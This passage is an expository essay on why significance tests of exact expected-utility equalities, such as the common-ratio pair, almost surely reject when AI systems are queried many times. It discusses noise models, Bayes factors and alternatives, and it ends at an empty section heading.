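# Why unlimited querying of AI systems makes exact expected-utility tests reject, and what to test instead

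## What does a significance test of expected-utility maximisation test?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Economists use it to model people and firms, and researchers have begun to check whether the choices of AI systems, mostly language models, fit it too.

The theory concerns gambles. A gamble is a list of possible consequences with a probability attached to each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a lottery with three prizes: a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. A utility function assigns a number to every consequence, with higher numbers for consequences the chooser likes better. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by its probability:

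EU(L) = Σ qᵢ u(xᵢ)

where qᵢ is the probability of consequence xᵢ and u(xᵢ) its utility. An expected-utility maximiser picks the gamble with the highest sum from every menu, using one fixed utility function throughout. The theory is permissive about tastes. A cautious chooser and a reckless one can both be maximisers, because their utility functions may rise with money at quite different rates. Its constraints fall on how one choice fits with another.

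John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified those constraints in the 1940s. Their theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out, uses four axioms about preferences over gambles. Completeness means that the chooser can rank any two gambles, and transitivity means that the rankings contain no cycles. Continuity means, roughly, that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be worth taking. Most of the experiments test the fourth axiom, independence. Suppose a chooser likes gamble A at least as much as gamble B. Independence requires the chooser to like a gamble that gives A with probability p, and a third gamble C otherwise, at least as much as one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise. This must hold whatever C is, because C is equally likely in both. Preferences meet all four axioms if and only if some utility function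 represents them as maximising expected utility.

### The common-ratio pair

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous a pair of problems that tests independence. The first is a choice between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. The second is a choice between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. A losing gamble pays nothing. Both winning probabilities in the second problem are one quarter of those in the first, so economists call the problems a common-ratio pair.

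Utility scales, like temperature scales, have no natural zero, so set the utility of $0 to 0. A maximiser then prefers the $3,000 option under these conditions:

Problem 1: u($3,000) > 0.80 × u($4,000)

Problem 2: 0.25 × u($3,000) > 0.20 × u($4,000)

Dividing the second line by 0.25 gives the first, so a maximiser with any utility function who prefers the $3,000 option in one problem must prefer it in the other. The independence axiom implies the same, because the second problem is a 25% chance of facing the first and a 75% chance of getting nothing.

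Most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents broke the pattern by choosing the sure $3,000 in the first problem and the $4,000 in the second. Economists call this combination the common-ratio effect. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) cites a 2023 count in which 78% of 143 studies found evidence consistent with it. These findings don't establish whether the choices are mistakes. A common defence is that certainty has a value of its own, and that a slight extra risk of getting nothing matters less when nothing is already the likely result.

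### Turning the equality into a test

To try the pair on an AI system, a tester queries it n times with each problem and records each choice. Language models usually generate their answers with some randomness, so the system can make different choices on the same problem. Its choice probability in the first problem, p₁, is the long-run share of queries on which it picks the $3,000 option, and p₂ is the corresponding share in the second. The tester can only estimate p₁ and p₂, using the shares in a finite sample.

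A maximiser with a strict preference and no randomness would choose the same option on every query, so a single inconsistent choice would rule out such a maximiser. Testers therefore allow for noise. If the noise affects both problems alike, expected utility implies p₁ = p₂. This condition is a noise model, and the equality depends on it. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox* cites earlier studies in which random choice produces a common-ratio effect even in an agent that maximises expected utility. We assume for now that the condition holds.

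The claim p₁ = p₂ then serves as the null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to reject. It is a point null, because it gives the difference between the two probabilities one exact value, zero. Statisticians have a standard test for such a difference. It divides the observed gap by the amount of variation that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (observed share 1 − observed share 2) / √(2s(1 − s)/n)

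where s is the average of the two observed shares. From z the tester computes a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. The tester rejects the null when the p-value falls below a cut-off chosen in advance, the significance level. By convention this is usually 5%, which corresponds to a z beyond 1.96 in either direction. A test at the 5% level wrongly rejects a true null about one time in twenty.

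Suppose a system picks the $3,000 option on 62 of 100 queries in the first problem and on 60 of 100 in the second. Then z is 0.29 and the p-value is 0.77. A gap at least this large would be common if the two probabilities were equal, so the test does not reject equality.

The test checks whether two probabilities are exactly equal, as they should be if the independence axiom and an assumption about noise both hold. This is much narrower than testing expected-utility maximisation, because a system could pass on this pair and fail on the next, or satisfy independence and have cyclic preferences. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, make a similar criticism of experiments on people, which typically use a few pairs of gambles and presume that subjects respect the more basic axioms. In their own experiment, each subject made 50 portfolio choices, dividing a budget among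 three securities that paid out in different, equally likely states. For 85.1% of subjects, the departures from basic consistency (including the rule against choosing a plainly worse gamble) were larger than the further departure specific to expected utility. A broader test would add problems and equalities, but its null hypothesis would still be a point null in the extended sense of a set of exact equalities, and it would be false if any one of them were false.

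### Why anyone wants a coherence certificate

A coherence certificate is a statement, based on a test, that a system's choices conform to expected utility. A tester may be tempted to issue one when the test does not reject. One reason to want such a certificate comes from an argument about what capable AI systems will be like.

The argument starts from how an agent can be exploited. An agent might like B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefer A to C. If it holds A, it will trade A for B and B for C, then pay a little to get A back. It then has what it started with, minus the payment, and a trading partner can repeat the cycle. Decision theorists call this a money pump. *There are no coherence theorems*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that attacks the argument, first sets out its general form. The first premise is that, according to certain theorems, an agent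 that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, which are strategies that another available strategy beats. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies. The conclusion is that they will be representable as expected-utility maximisers. The second premise is somewhat intuitive. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* considers a very advanced AI system whose self-defeating habits were removed by whatever process made it so capable.

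If the conclusion is right, a certificate would confirm that a well-understood theory applies to the system. But every step of the argument is disputed. The forum post denies that the required kind of theorem exists. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose paper *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* Riley Harris summarised for the Global Priorities Institute, denies that AI systems will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it requires maximising expected utility, and that we could predict an agent's behaviour from the fact that it is a maximiser. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) takes the middle position that the arguments suggest some pressure towards coherence but don't make it inevitable. This position seems the most defensible, and it makes testing more useful, because we don't know how strong the pressure is and so can't infer how coherent any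 particular system is.

Economists have a more practical motive. Evaluating a language model usually requires an answer key or human judges, and both are expensive. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using the axioms instead. A tester can give a model thousands of generated choice problems and check whether its answers are consistent with one another, without knowing which are correct. Because the theorems are if-and-only-if results, once a model's answers satisfy every condition in the relevant theorem, no further test of the same data can reject the model on that standard of rationality. The guarantee does not extend to new queries. Andrews warns that a perfectly coherent model can still pursue terrible goals, and he proposes continuous penalties for inconsistency rather than significance tests.

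*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that the models in its sample "largely adhere" to its measures of the axioms of utility theory, but do not adhere to one of its six conditions, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition requires that adding a third option to the menu leave the relative standing of the first two unchanged, and it is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests language models against the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Andrews summarises its results as widespread violations, with substantially better compliance from models that use additional reasoning. "Largely" and "widespread" describe the degree of compliance or violation, which a significance test does not measure.

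### The verdict follows the number of queries

The system discussed earlier chose the $3,000 option 62% of the time in one problem and 60% in the other. With 100 queries per problem, the p-value was 0.77. If the observed shares stay the same but the number of queries rises to 10,000 per problem, z is 2.9 and the p-value is 0.004, so the test rejects. It starts to reject at about 4,570 queries per problem, so percentages that count as a violation of expected utility above that number could have earned the system a certificate with fewer queries.

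This happens because z is the observed gap divided by its standard error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of n. For the same gap, a hundred times as many queries make z ten times as large, so any fixed nonzero gap eventually becomes statistically significant.

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. The table gives approximate power at the 5% level for three systems, none of which satisfies p₁ = p₂ exactly.

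| Queries per problem | p₁ = 70%, p₂ = 50% | p₁ = 62%, p₂ = 60% | p₁ = 60.1%, p₂ = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | 6% | 5% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 15% | 5% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 83% | 5% |
| 100,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 30% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

An entry near 5% means that the test rejects hardly more often than it would if the null hypothesis were true. With 100 queries per problem, the system with the two-point gap passes 94% of the time, so a pass tells the tester almost nothing about whether the gap exists. A rejection doesn't show how large the gap is either. The chance of rejecting is 83% both for a twenty-point gap with 100 queries and for a two-point gap with 10,000, although the first gap is ten times as large. Even the last system, which departs from equality by one choice in a thousand, fails almost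 every time with ten million queries per problem. The table shows that rejection becomes more likely as the number of queries grows, but it takes a proof to show that rejection becomes certain in the limit.

Economists met this difficulty long before anyone tested a language model. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, objected to the usual way of testing whether firms maximise profits and consumers maximise utility. Such a test might check whether two estimated parameters sum to one, because exact optimisation implies that they do. Varian argued that "exact optimization isn't a very interesting hypothesis", since hardly any firm or consumer optimises exactly. Dembo and colleagues later found results consistent with this. None of their subjects made choices that fitted expected utility perfectly, but 16.1% did once the analysis allowed for waste of up to 5% of each budget.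 In Varian's view, economists usually want to know whether optimisation is a reasonable description of behaviour, and near-optimisation is for most purposes as good as exact optimisation. With enough data, the conventional test rejects exact optimisation even when behaviour is nearly optimal, and the test statistic typically doesn't show whether the agent is close to optimal or far from it.

Varian's remedy was to separate statistical significance from economic significance. A deviation is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large, and economically significant if it costs enough to matter. In the second common-ratio problem, the two gambles are worth $750 and $800 on average, a difference of $50. For a chooser who cares only about average winnings, moving two choices in every hundred from one gamble to the other changes the result by $1 per query. This amount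 doesn't depend on the number of queries, but the p-value goes from unremarkable after a hundred queries to vanishingly small after ten million.

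## Why does rejection become certain as the sample grows?

The power table does not show whether every nonzero gap between p₁ and p₂ eventually leads to rejection, or whether a system that fails at one sample size might pass at a larger one. A short proof settles both questions.

### The proof for a common-ratio pair

Suppose a tester queries the system n times with each problem, the answers are independent of one another, and p₁ and p₂ stay fixed throughout. Suppose also that the gap d = p₁ − p₂ is not zero. Write p̂₁ and p̂₂ for the observed shares. The proof is simplest with a test statistic that estimates the variation in each problem separately:

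Z = √n (p̂₁ − p̂₂) / σ̂, where σ̂² = p̂₁(1 − p̂₁) + p̂₂(1 − p̂₂)

The earlier z averages the two shares before estimating the variation. The two statistics are nearly equal when the gap is small, and the proof works for both. σ² is the same expression with the true choice probabilities in place of the observed shares. It is positive unless the system never varies its answer to either problem.

The proof uses the strong law of large numbers. As the number of independent trials grows, the observed share of successes converges to the true probability almost surely, which means with probability one. A system with p₁ = 62% could in principle pick the $3,000 option on every query forever, but all the runs that fail to converge have a combined probability of zero.

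By the strong law, p̂₁ − p̂₂ converges to d and σ̂ converges to σ. Dividing Z by √n therefore gives a quantity that settles down:

Z/√n = (p̂₁ − p̂₂)/σ̂ → d/σ almost surely

Since d/σ is not zero, |Z| grows without bound, roughly in proportion to √n. Once n is large enough, |Z|/√n stays above half of |d|/σ. When n also exceeds (3.92σ/d)², |Z| stays above 1.96, so the test rejects at every larger sample size. A higher fixed cut-off only delays this.

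For the system with the two-point gap (62% against 60%), d/σ is 0.029, so Z rises from about 2.9 at 10,000 queries per problem to 29 at a million and 290 at a hundred million. Chance typically moves Z only about one unit above or below these values, however large the sample.

The result is stronger than consistency, which means that the test's power against any fixed gap tends to one. *Any P-Value Distinguishable from Zero is Insufficiently Informative* (2015), a post on the statistics blog Three-Toed Sloth, proves a claim of the weaker kind, that the p-value is very probably tiny at any sufficiently large n. A test with this property could still reject at one sample size and fail to reject at a larger one. Suppose a test fails to reject with probability 1/n at sample size n, independently at each n. Its power tends to one, but because the failures are independent and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3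 + … is infinite, the test will almost surely fail to reject at infinitely many sample sizes.

The common-ratio test does not keep returning to non-rejection in this way, because its chance of missing the gap falls much faster than 1/n. For the two-point gap, that chance is 17% at 10,000 queries per problem, 1.6% at 20,000 and about three in ten trillion at 100,000. The sum of these probabilities over all n is finite, so the test almost surely misses the gap only finitely many times. Power is the share of testers who would reject if they all stopped at the same n. The almost-sure result applies to a single tester who keeps adding queries to one dataset, whose verdict may change a few times but eventually becomes a permanent rejection.

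### How many queries a given gap requires

The proof doesn't say how long rejection takes, but the normal approximation does. At large n, Z varies around √n d/σ with a standard deviation of about one. A normal variable exceeds a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. For 80% power at the 5% level, the mean of Z must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 in size, which gives

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / d² queries per problem.

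The table applies this formula to a system with p₁ = 70%, and adds two more demanding standards.

| Gap d | 80% power, 5% level | 99% power, 5% level | 80% power, one-in-a-million level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 350 | 830 | 1,500 |
| 0.01 | 33,000 | 78,000 | 140,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.3 million | 7.7 million | 14 million |
| 0.0001 | 330 million | 770 million | 1.4 billion |

Detecting a gap one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many queries, because the required sample is proportional to 1/d². The significance level matters far less, since lowering it from 5% to one in a million multiplies the required sample by only about four.

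No single sample size is large enough to reliably detect every gap. With ten million queries per problem and choice probabilities near 60%, the test rejects only about 7% of the time when the gap is one choice in ten thousand. The test is certain to reject any false null hypothesis eventually, but a tester with a fixed budget will always pass some systems that aren't exactly coherent.

### How fast the p-value falls

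While Z grows like √n, the p-value shrinks exponentially. The chance that a standard normal variable lands further from zero than a large Z is roughly e^(−Z²/2), and Z² grows in proportion to n. Taking logarithms gives

(1/n) ln(p-value) → −d²/(2σ²)

*Any P-Value Distinguishable from Zero is Insufficiently Informative* derives this rate for a test of a single mean, and the same derivation works for a difference between two shares. The derivation uses the normal curve far into its tails, where it approximates the distribution of counts poorly. To get an exact rate, the post uses large deviations theory, the branch of probability that deals with very unlikely events.

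The central quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a choice between two options, with a true choice probability p and a hypothetical one q, it is

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Sanov's theorem, applied to this case, says that a system with choice probability q will produce a share near p in n queries with a probability of roughly e^(−n KL(p, q)). The null hypothesis p₁ = p₂ allows any common value q in the two problems, so the relevant q is the one that makes the observed shares least surprising. The rate is

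min over q of KL(p₁, q) + KL(p₂, q)

and the minimum is at the average of p₁ and p₂. In other words, the rate is the divergence between the true choice probabilities and the nearest ones that the null hypothesis allows. The most efficient tests attain it. For a null made of many equalities, the same minimum runs over all the problems together, and it is positive as soon as one equality fails.

For choice probabilities of 70% and 50%, the rate is 0.042, so in a large sample every additional 55 queries per problem divide the p-value by about ten. The same reduction takes about 5,500 additional queries per problem for 62% and 60%, and about 2.2 million for 60.1% and 60%. When the gap d is small, the exact rate is close to d²/(2σ²), so halving the gap divides the rate by about four.

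The statistician R. R. Bahadur used this rate to define a test's efficiency, so a more efficient test is one whose p-value shrinks faster when the null hypothesis is false. This is a sensible way to compare tests on the same data, but a tiny p-value need not mean a large deviation. With about 270,000 queries per problem, even the two-point gap produces a p-value of around 10⁻⁵⁰.

### Is exact equality ever true?

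The proof assumes that the null hypothesis is false. One geometric argument suggests that it almost always is. The possible pairs (p₁, p₂) form a square with sides of length one, and the pairs with p₁ = p₂ form its diagonal. The diagonal has no area, so it is a measure-zero set. Someone who spreads their uncertainty smoothly over the square, without concentrating any probability on the diagonal, therefore gives exact equality a probability of zero before seeing any data.

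This doesn't prove that the null is false, because there can be good reasons to give the diagonal positive prior probability. Suppose a program calculates expected utilities exactly, then uses a random draw to pick the worse option 5% of the time. Its choice probabilities in the two problems are equal by construction. The geometrical argument is persuasive only if the way a system makes its choices doesn't force these probabilities to be equal.

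In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1967) claimed that a point null is practically always false in the biological and social sciences. Many factors influence any outcome worth studying, so two groups can have exactly the same average only if all these factors are equal on average in both groups, or if their differences happen to cancel exactly. Meehl and his colleague David Lykken analysed data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, with 45 miscellaneous variables that included birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. They found a statistically significant association in 91% of the pairs of variables.

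Meehl conceded that his argument was less convincing for true experiments, in which the researcher assigns treatments at random. He still expected almost any manipulation to have some effect, apart from trivial ones such as slightly changing the word order of the instructions. Querying an AI system is closer to such an experiment than to a survey of schoolchildren, since the tester controls what the system receives. But the two problems in a common-ratio pair differ in their probabilities, not just their word order, and a language model calculates its answer from the text of the prompt. Unless the model's choice depends only on how the expected utilities compare, there is no reason for the two choice probabilities to be exactly equal. It is therefore reasonable to presume the null is false for such a model, although this is a judgement about how the model works, not a proof.

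If the null is true, a larger sample does not make rejection more likely. Z is then approximately standard normal at every large n, so the test rejects about 5% of the time at any sample size fixed in advance. A tester who checks repeatedly as the data arrive runs a higher risk of a false rejection. Daniel (2010) illustrated this with a simulation in *large data set implies rejection of null?*, a post on a statistics mailing list. He compared two sets of random numbers drawn from the same distribution and obtained p-values of 0.60, 0.48 and 0.80 with one million, ten million and a hundred million observations. The common saying that a big enough sample will reject any null hypothesis holds only for point nulls that are false.

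### The history of the problem

Statisticians were arguing about this in the 1930s. In *Revisiting the Large n (Sample Size) Problem*, Spanos (2023) traces the complaint to Joseph Berkson, who wrote in 1938 about the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether counts fit a hypothesis. Berkson said that with about 200,000 observations, the p-value will fall below any usual significance level, and that if a researcher knows in advance what the p-value will be, "it is no test at all". Ronald Fisher had described the same property as an advantage in 1935, because a larger experiment can detect smaller departures from the null.

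In 1942 Berkson returned to the subject with an example from one of Fisher's books, a test of whether some biological data followed a straight line. Berkson had plotted the data and thought the line was as straight as one could expect in biology. Fisher replied that an objective test had found a decidedly significant departure, and that Berkson was trusting his subjective impressions. Both could be right if the departure was real but small. Spanos considers the example unfortunate because it tested an assumption of the statistical model, while the wider dispute was about testing a parameter within a model. But the example seems apt for expected utility, since testing whether a curve is exactly straight is much like testing whether a system is exactly coherent.

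Meehl noticed that whether a larger sample helps or hurts a theory depends on which hypothesis serves as the null. A theory in psychology typically predicts that two groups differ, and the null is that they don't. More data make that null easier to reject, so the theory succeeds more easily. The mathematics is the same in physics, but a physical theory typically predicts an exact value, which itself serves as the null, so more data make it harder for the theory to survive.

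In tests of expected utility, as in physics, the theory itself predicts the exact equality being tested. Gelman (2026), in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and*, argues that scientists learn something when they finally have enough data to reject a model they take seriously. Circular planetary orbits gave way to ellipses, and ellipses eventually gave way to general relativity. This suggests a defence of the conventional test, since a researcher who wants to describe better how a language model chooses should welcome a test that can detect small failures of expected utility. The defence doesn't help a tester who wants to issue a coherence certificate, because that tester is asking, as Varian did, whether the theory describes behaviour reasonably well. Gelman doesn't expect the strong models of social science to fit reality, and would rather improve them continually than compare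 them by their p-values.

By the 2010s, samples that Berkson had treated as extreme were easy to obtain. *Too Big to Fail* (Lin, Lucas and Shmueli, 2013) examined information systems research, where the internet had made samples of well over 10,000 observations common. It found that many papers relied only on a low p-value and the sign of a coefficient to support their hypotheses. Its own example used more than 300,000 camera sales on eBay. With samples this large, researchers risk claiming support for effects too small to matter. When expected utility is the null hypothesis, the same mistake can lead testers to condemn a system for trivial deviations.

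### A significance level that shrinks with the sample

One response is to demand stronger evidence from larger samples. Erich Lehmann proposed in 1958 that the significance level should fall as the sample grows, to offset the rise in power. In 1982 I. J. Good suggested a rule of thumb, which Spanos reproduces, of multiplying the p-value by √(n/100), up to a maximum of 0.5, and treating the result as if it came from a sample of 100. Comparing this standardised p-value with 5% amounts to using a significance level of 0.5% when n is 10,000 and 0.05% when n is a million.

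If n is the number of queries per problem, Good's rule postpones rejection for the two-point gap from about 4,570 queries to about 9,300. It can't do much more because the cut-off for Z rises very slowly as the significance level α falls. For small α, the cut-off is roughly √(2 ln(1/α)). If α shrinks like 1/√n, or like any other power of n, the cut-off grows only like √(ln n). For every nonzero gap, |Z| grows like √n and eventually exceeds the cut-off, so the proof needs almost no change.

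With a shrinking level, the test wrongly rejects a true null less and less often. *Any P-Value Distinguishable from Zero is Insufficiently Informative* includes this property in its definition of a consistent test. But the null is true only for systems that satisfy the equality exactly. For systems that nearly satisfy it, Spanos is right that reducing the level alleviates the problem without addressing it.

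To prevent rejection altogether, the significance level has to fall exponentially. If α = e^(−cn) for some constant c, the test eventually rejects only gaps where d²/(2σ²) is greater than c. To avoid rejecting because of the two-point gap, c must be at least 0.00042, which means a significance level of about 10⁻¹⁸³ at a million queries per problem. Such a level would be hard to justify on ordinary grounds. Since choosing c amounts to choosing which gaps to tolerate, it would be clearer to state that tolerance directly.

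### A Bayes factor

Bayesian statistics offers a different response. A Bayes factor divides the probability of the data under the null hypothesis by their average probability under the alternative. Taking this average requires a prior distribution, which says how plausible each size of gap is if the null is false. For a null with one exact value, normally distributed data and a normal prior as wide as the spread of a single observation, Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, gives the Bayes factor in favour of the null as

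B = √(1 + n) × e^(−Z²/(2(1 + 1/n)))

The p-value depends only on Z, whereas the Bayes factor B also depends on n. If Z stays the same while n grows, B rises without limit, so a highly significant result can still favour the null. Harold Jeffreys pointed this out in the 1930s, and Dennis Lindley drew attention to it in 1957. Statisticians call it Lindley's paradox or the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

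Wijayatunga discusses a test of whether the probability of success is exactly one half, based on 104,490,000 trials. The observed share of successes was 0.5001768, which gives a z of about 3.6 and a p-value of about 0.0003, so a conventional test rejects the null. But the formula above gives a Bayes factor of about 15 in favour of the null, because a share so close to one half would be surprising if the true probability could easily have been anywhere between zero and one.

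This protection for a nearly coherent system disappears as the sample grows, as the next table shows for the system with choice probabilities of 62% and 60%. Each row assumes that the observed gap equals the true gap.

| Queries per problem | Z | p-value | Good's standardised p-value | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 21 to 1 for the null |
| 5,000 | 2.1 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 9 to 1 for the null |
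| 10,000 | 2.9 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 1.5 to 1 for the null |
| 20,000 | 4.1 | 0.00004 | 0.0006 | 32 to 1 against the null |
| 100,000 | 9.2 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | over 10¹⁵ to 1 against the null |

The Bayes factor B falls below 1, and favors rejecting the null, at about 11,100 queries per problem. It then drops quickly toward zero, because the exponential term shrinks far faster than √(1 + n) grows. Rejecting the null when B is below 1 is equivalent to rejecting it when |Z| exceeds about √(ln n), which is 3.0 at 10,000 queries and only 4.3 at a hundred million. At a hundred million queries, even a gap of one choice in a thousand gives a Z of about 14.

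Wijayatunga explains why the paradox can't protect a false null indefinitely. Z can stay constant as n grows only if the observed gap shrinks towards zero, which happens only if the null is true. If the true gap is fixed and nonzero, Z goes to infinity. A Z of 2.9 corresponds to a two-point gap with 10,000 queries per problem but to a gap of about 0.06 points with ten million. The paradox compares results like these, which come from systems with very different degrees of incoherence, and doesn't describe what happens to one system as queries accumulate. The p-value and the Bayes factor can still disagree about a single experiment. In the ten-million case, the p-value is 0.004 while the Bayes factor favours the null by about 47 to 1.

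The length of the delay also depends on the prior. Making the prior one-tenth as wide moves the turning point in the table from 11,100 queries to about 4,700. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs priors for which the Bayes factor at a given Z does not depend on n. These priors remove the paradox, but they also remove the extra protection in large samples.

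Using a Bayes factor to support a certificate also requires a prior probability for the null, often one half, to turn the factor into a probability that the null is true. This puts much of the prior probability on the diagonal of the square, even though the main objection to the point null was that most systems have no reason to be there. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) notes that replacing the point null with an interval avoids the paradox. An interval of small gaps corresponds to a strip around the diagonal, which has area, unlike the diagonal itself. A system can lie inside the strip without any exact cancellation, and if it does, more queries will strengthen the evidence in its favour.

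## Which versions of the expected-utility hypothesis does this affect?

The proof that rejection becomes certain applies to the equality p₁ = p₂, which isn't part of expected utility theory. The theory ranks gambles but doesn't imply how often a system will pick the lower-ranked one, so a tester must add a noise model to derive choice probabilities. Different noise models give different choice probabilities for the same preferences, and some versions of the hypothesis contain no exact equalities.

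### What three noise models imply for a common-ratio pair

Under a constant-error model, the system picks the gamble with the higher expected utility except on a fixed fraction e of queries. The earlier program that picked the worse option 5% of the time is an example, with e = 0.05. Because a maximiser prefers the same option in both problems, its probability of picking the $3,000 option is 1 − e in both or e in both, so p₁ = p₂. The model is restrictive because, unless the system is indifferent between two gambles, it must pick each with probability e or 1 − e.

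In a random-preference model, the system draws a utility function from some distribution on each query and maximises expected utility exactly for that function. Every function it might draw ranks the two options the same way in both problems, so p₁ = p₂ whatever the distribution. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave axioms for this model in 2006. Their main axiom, linearity, is a version of independence for choice probabilities, so mixing both options with the same third gamble must leave the probabilities unchanged. The model stretches the definition of a maximiser, because the system doesn't maximise a single utility function across all its choices.

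A logit model keeps one fixed utility function but makes errors more common when the gambles are close. Let Δ be the difference in expected utility in the first problem, u($3,000) − 0.80 × u($4,000). The model sets

ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) = λΔ

where λ is a positive number that measures how closely choices follow expected utility. The left-hand side is the log-odds of p₁. In the second problem the difference in expected utility is 0.25 × u($3,000) − 0.20 × u($4,000), which is 0.25Δ. Therefore

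log-odds(p₂) = 0.25λΔ = 0.25 × log-odds(p₁)

The unknown λ and u no longer appear. Dividing the winning probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so the system makes more errors in the second problem. The two choice probabilities are equal only if the system is indifferent, and then both are one half.

### An exact maximiser that fails the test

A logit maximiser with p₁ = 0.70 has log-odds of 0.847 in the first problem and a quarter of that, 0.212, in the second, so p₂ ≈ 0.55. By the sample-size formula, the test of p₁ = p₂ has 80% power at about 166 queries per problem. With 1,000 queries per problem, Z is typically around 6.9 and the p-value about six in a trillion. Yet the system ranks gambles by one fixed utility function, and its preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms exactly.

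| p₁ | p₂ for a logit maximiser | Gap in percentage points | Queries per problem for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 50.5% | 1.5 | 17,400 |
| 60% | 52.5% | 7.5 | 690 |
| 70% | 55.3% | 14.7 | 166 |
| 90% | 63.4% | 26.6 | 36 |

The rejection is statistically correct because p₁ does differ from p₂, so neither more data nor a stricter significance level would fix the problem. The mistake is to infer incoherent preferences from unequal choice probabilities. The direction of the gap is also misleading. A logit maximiser that prefers the sure $3,000 picks the $3,000 option less often in the second problem, which looks like the common-ratio effect. One that prefers the $4,000 gamble shows the reverse pattern.

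A tester who assumes logit noise could instead test whether log-odds(p₂) = 0.25 × log-odds(p₁), and the logit maximiser would pass. But this is another exact equality, and it will be false if the noise model is even slightly wrong. Suppose the noise is normal, as in the probit model that economists often use in place of logit. A probit maximiser with p₁ = 0.70 has a p₂ of 55.22%, while the logit equality requires 55.28%. With five to six million queries per problem, the test would have 80% power to reject this maximiser as well.

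### How much of the common-ratio effect is noise?

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* that this problem undermines much of the evidence on human choice. They distinguish a common-ratio effect, a pattern in observed choices, from a common-ratio preference, an underlying ranking that violates expected utility even without noise. Their result covers logit noise and many other kinds of noise. Suppose the noise has the same shape in both problems but, relative to the gambles' difference in expected utility, is k times as large in the second. The choice probabilities are the same in both problems if k is 1, and otherwise differ for every chooser who isn't exactly indifferent. In Kahneman and Tversky's pair, k is 4 for an expected-utility maximiser whose utilities receive the same additive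 noise in both problems.

As an alternative to paired choices, McGranaghan and colleagues asked people for valuations. For Kahneman and Tversky's pair, the first question would be what sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and the second would be what amount, won with a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Expected utility requires the same answer to both. If the noise in the two answers is symmetric around a common centre, each answer should exceed the other half the time. In an online experiment with 900 participants, they found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference. They also gave the same people paired choices, and showed how noise can produce the common-ratio effect in people without the preference.

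The method still has the large-sample problem, because "half the time" is itself an exact value. It also needs its own assumptions. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, by the economists Federico Echenique and Gerelt Tserenjigmid, proves that an expected-utility maximiser with additive noise can produce any pair of positive average valuations, given a suitable utility function and noise. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) finds a similar difficulty in comparing choices with valuations. A simple equality is justified if the noise is identical in the two tasks, but if the noise differs, the range of results compatible with stable preferences can be much wider.

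Echenique and Tserenjigmid also deny that a chooser with additive noise is a proper expected-utility maximiser. In one of their examples, the chooser picks between $10 for sure and a 90% chance of $30, with utilities of 8 and 12 for the two prizes. The noise added to each gamble's expected utility is uniform between −1 and 1. The chooser never picks the $10, because the noise can't close the gap of 2.8 in expected utility. When both winning probabilities fall to a quarter, the gap is only 0.7, and the chooser picks the $10 gamble 21% of the time. Such noise can even lead someone to choose a smaller chance of the same prize. Echenique and Tserenjigmid regard random preference as the better extension of expected utility, and under that model the test of p₁ = p₂ is sound.

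Which side is right depends on what the tester wants to know. The logit maximiser passes if the tester is looking for a stable expected-utility ranking behind the choices. It fails if every choice has to fit some expected-utility ranking, and a trading partner could profit when it occasionally chooses a plainly worse gamble. Tests of language models have used additive noise. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) consider exact maximisation too strict a standard and add a random term to the expected utility of each action. The most common assumption about that term gives the logit model, although their tests don't require it.

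Noise probably doesn't account for all human violations of expected utility. *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice* fitted combinations of noise models and theories to choices by two samples of 46 people, each given 90 pairs of gambles. The best fit combined random preference and constant error with rank-dependent theory, a rival theory in which people weight probabilities unevenly. Loomes and Pogrebna (2014), in *Testing for independence while allowing for probabilistic choice*, found that adding random noise to a theory that includes the independence axiom couldn't explain most individuals' departures from it. These results are about people, and there is no strong reason to expect a language model's errors to have the same form.

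### Inequalities instead of equalities

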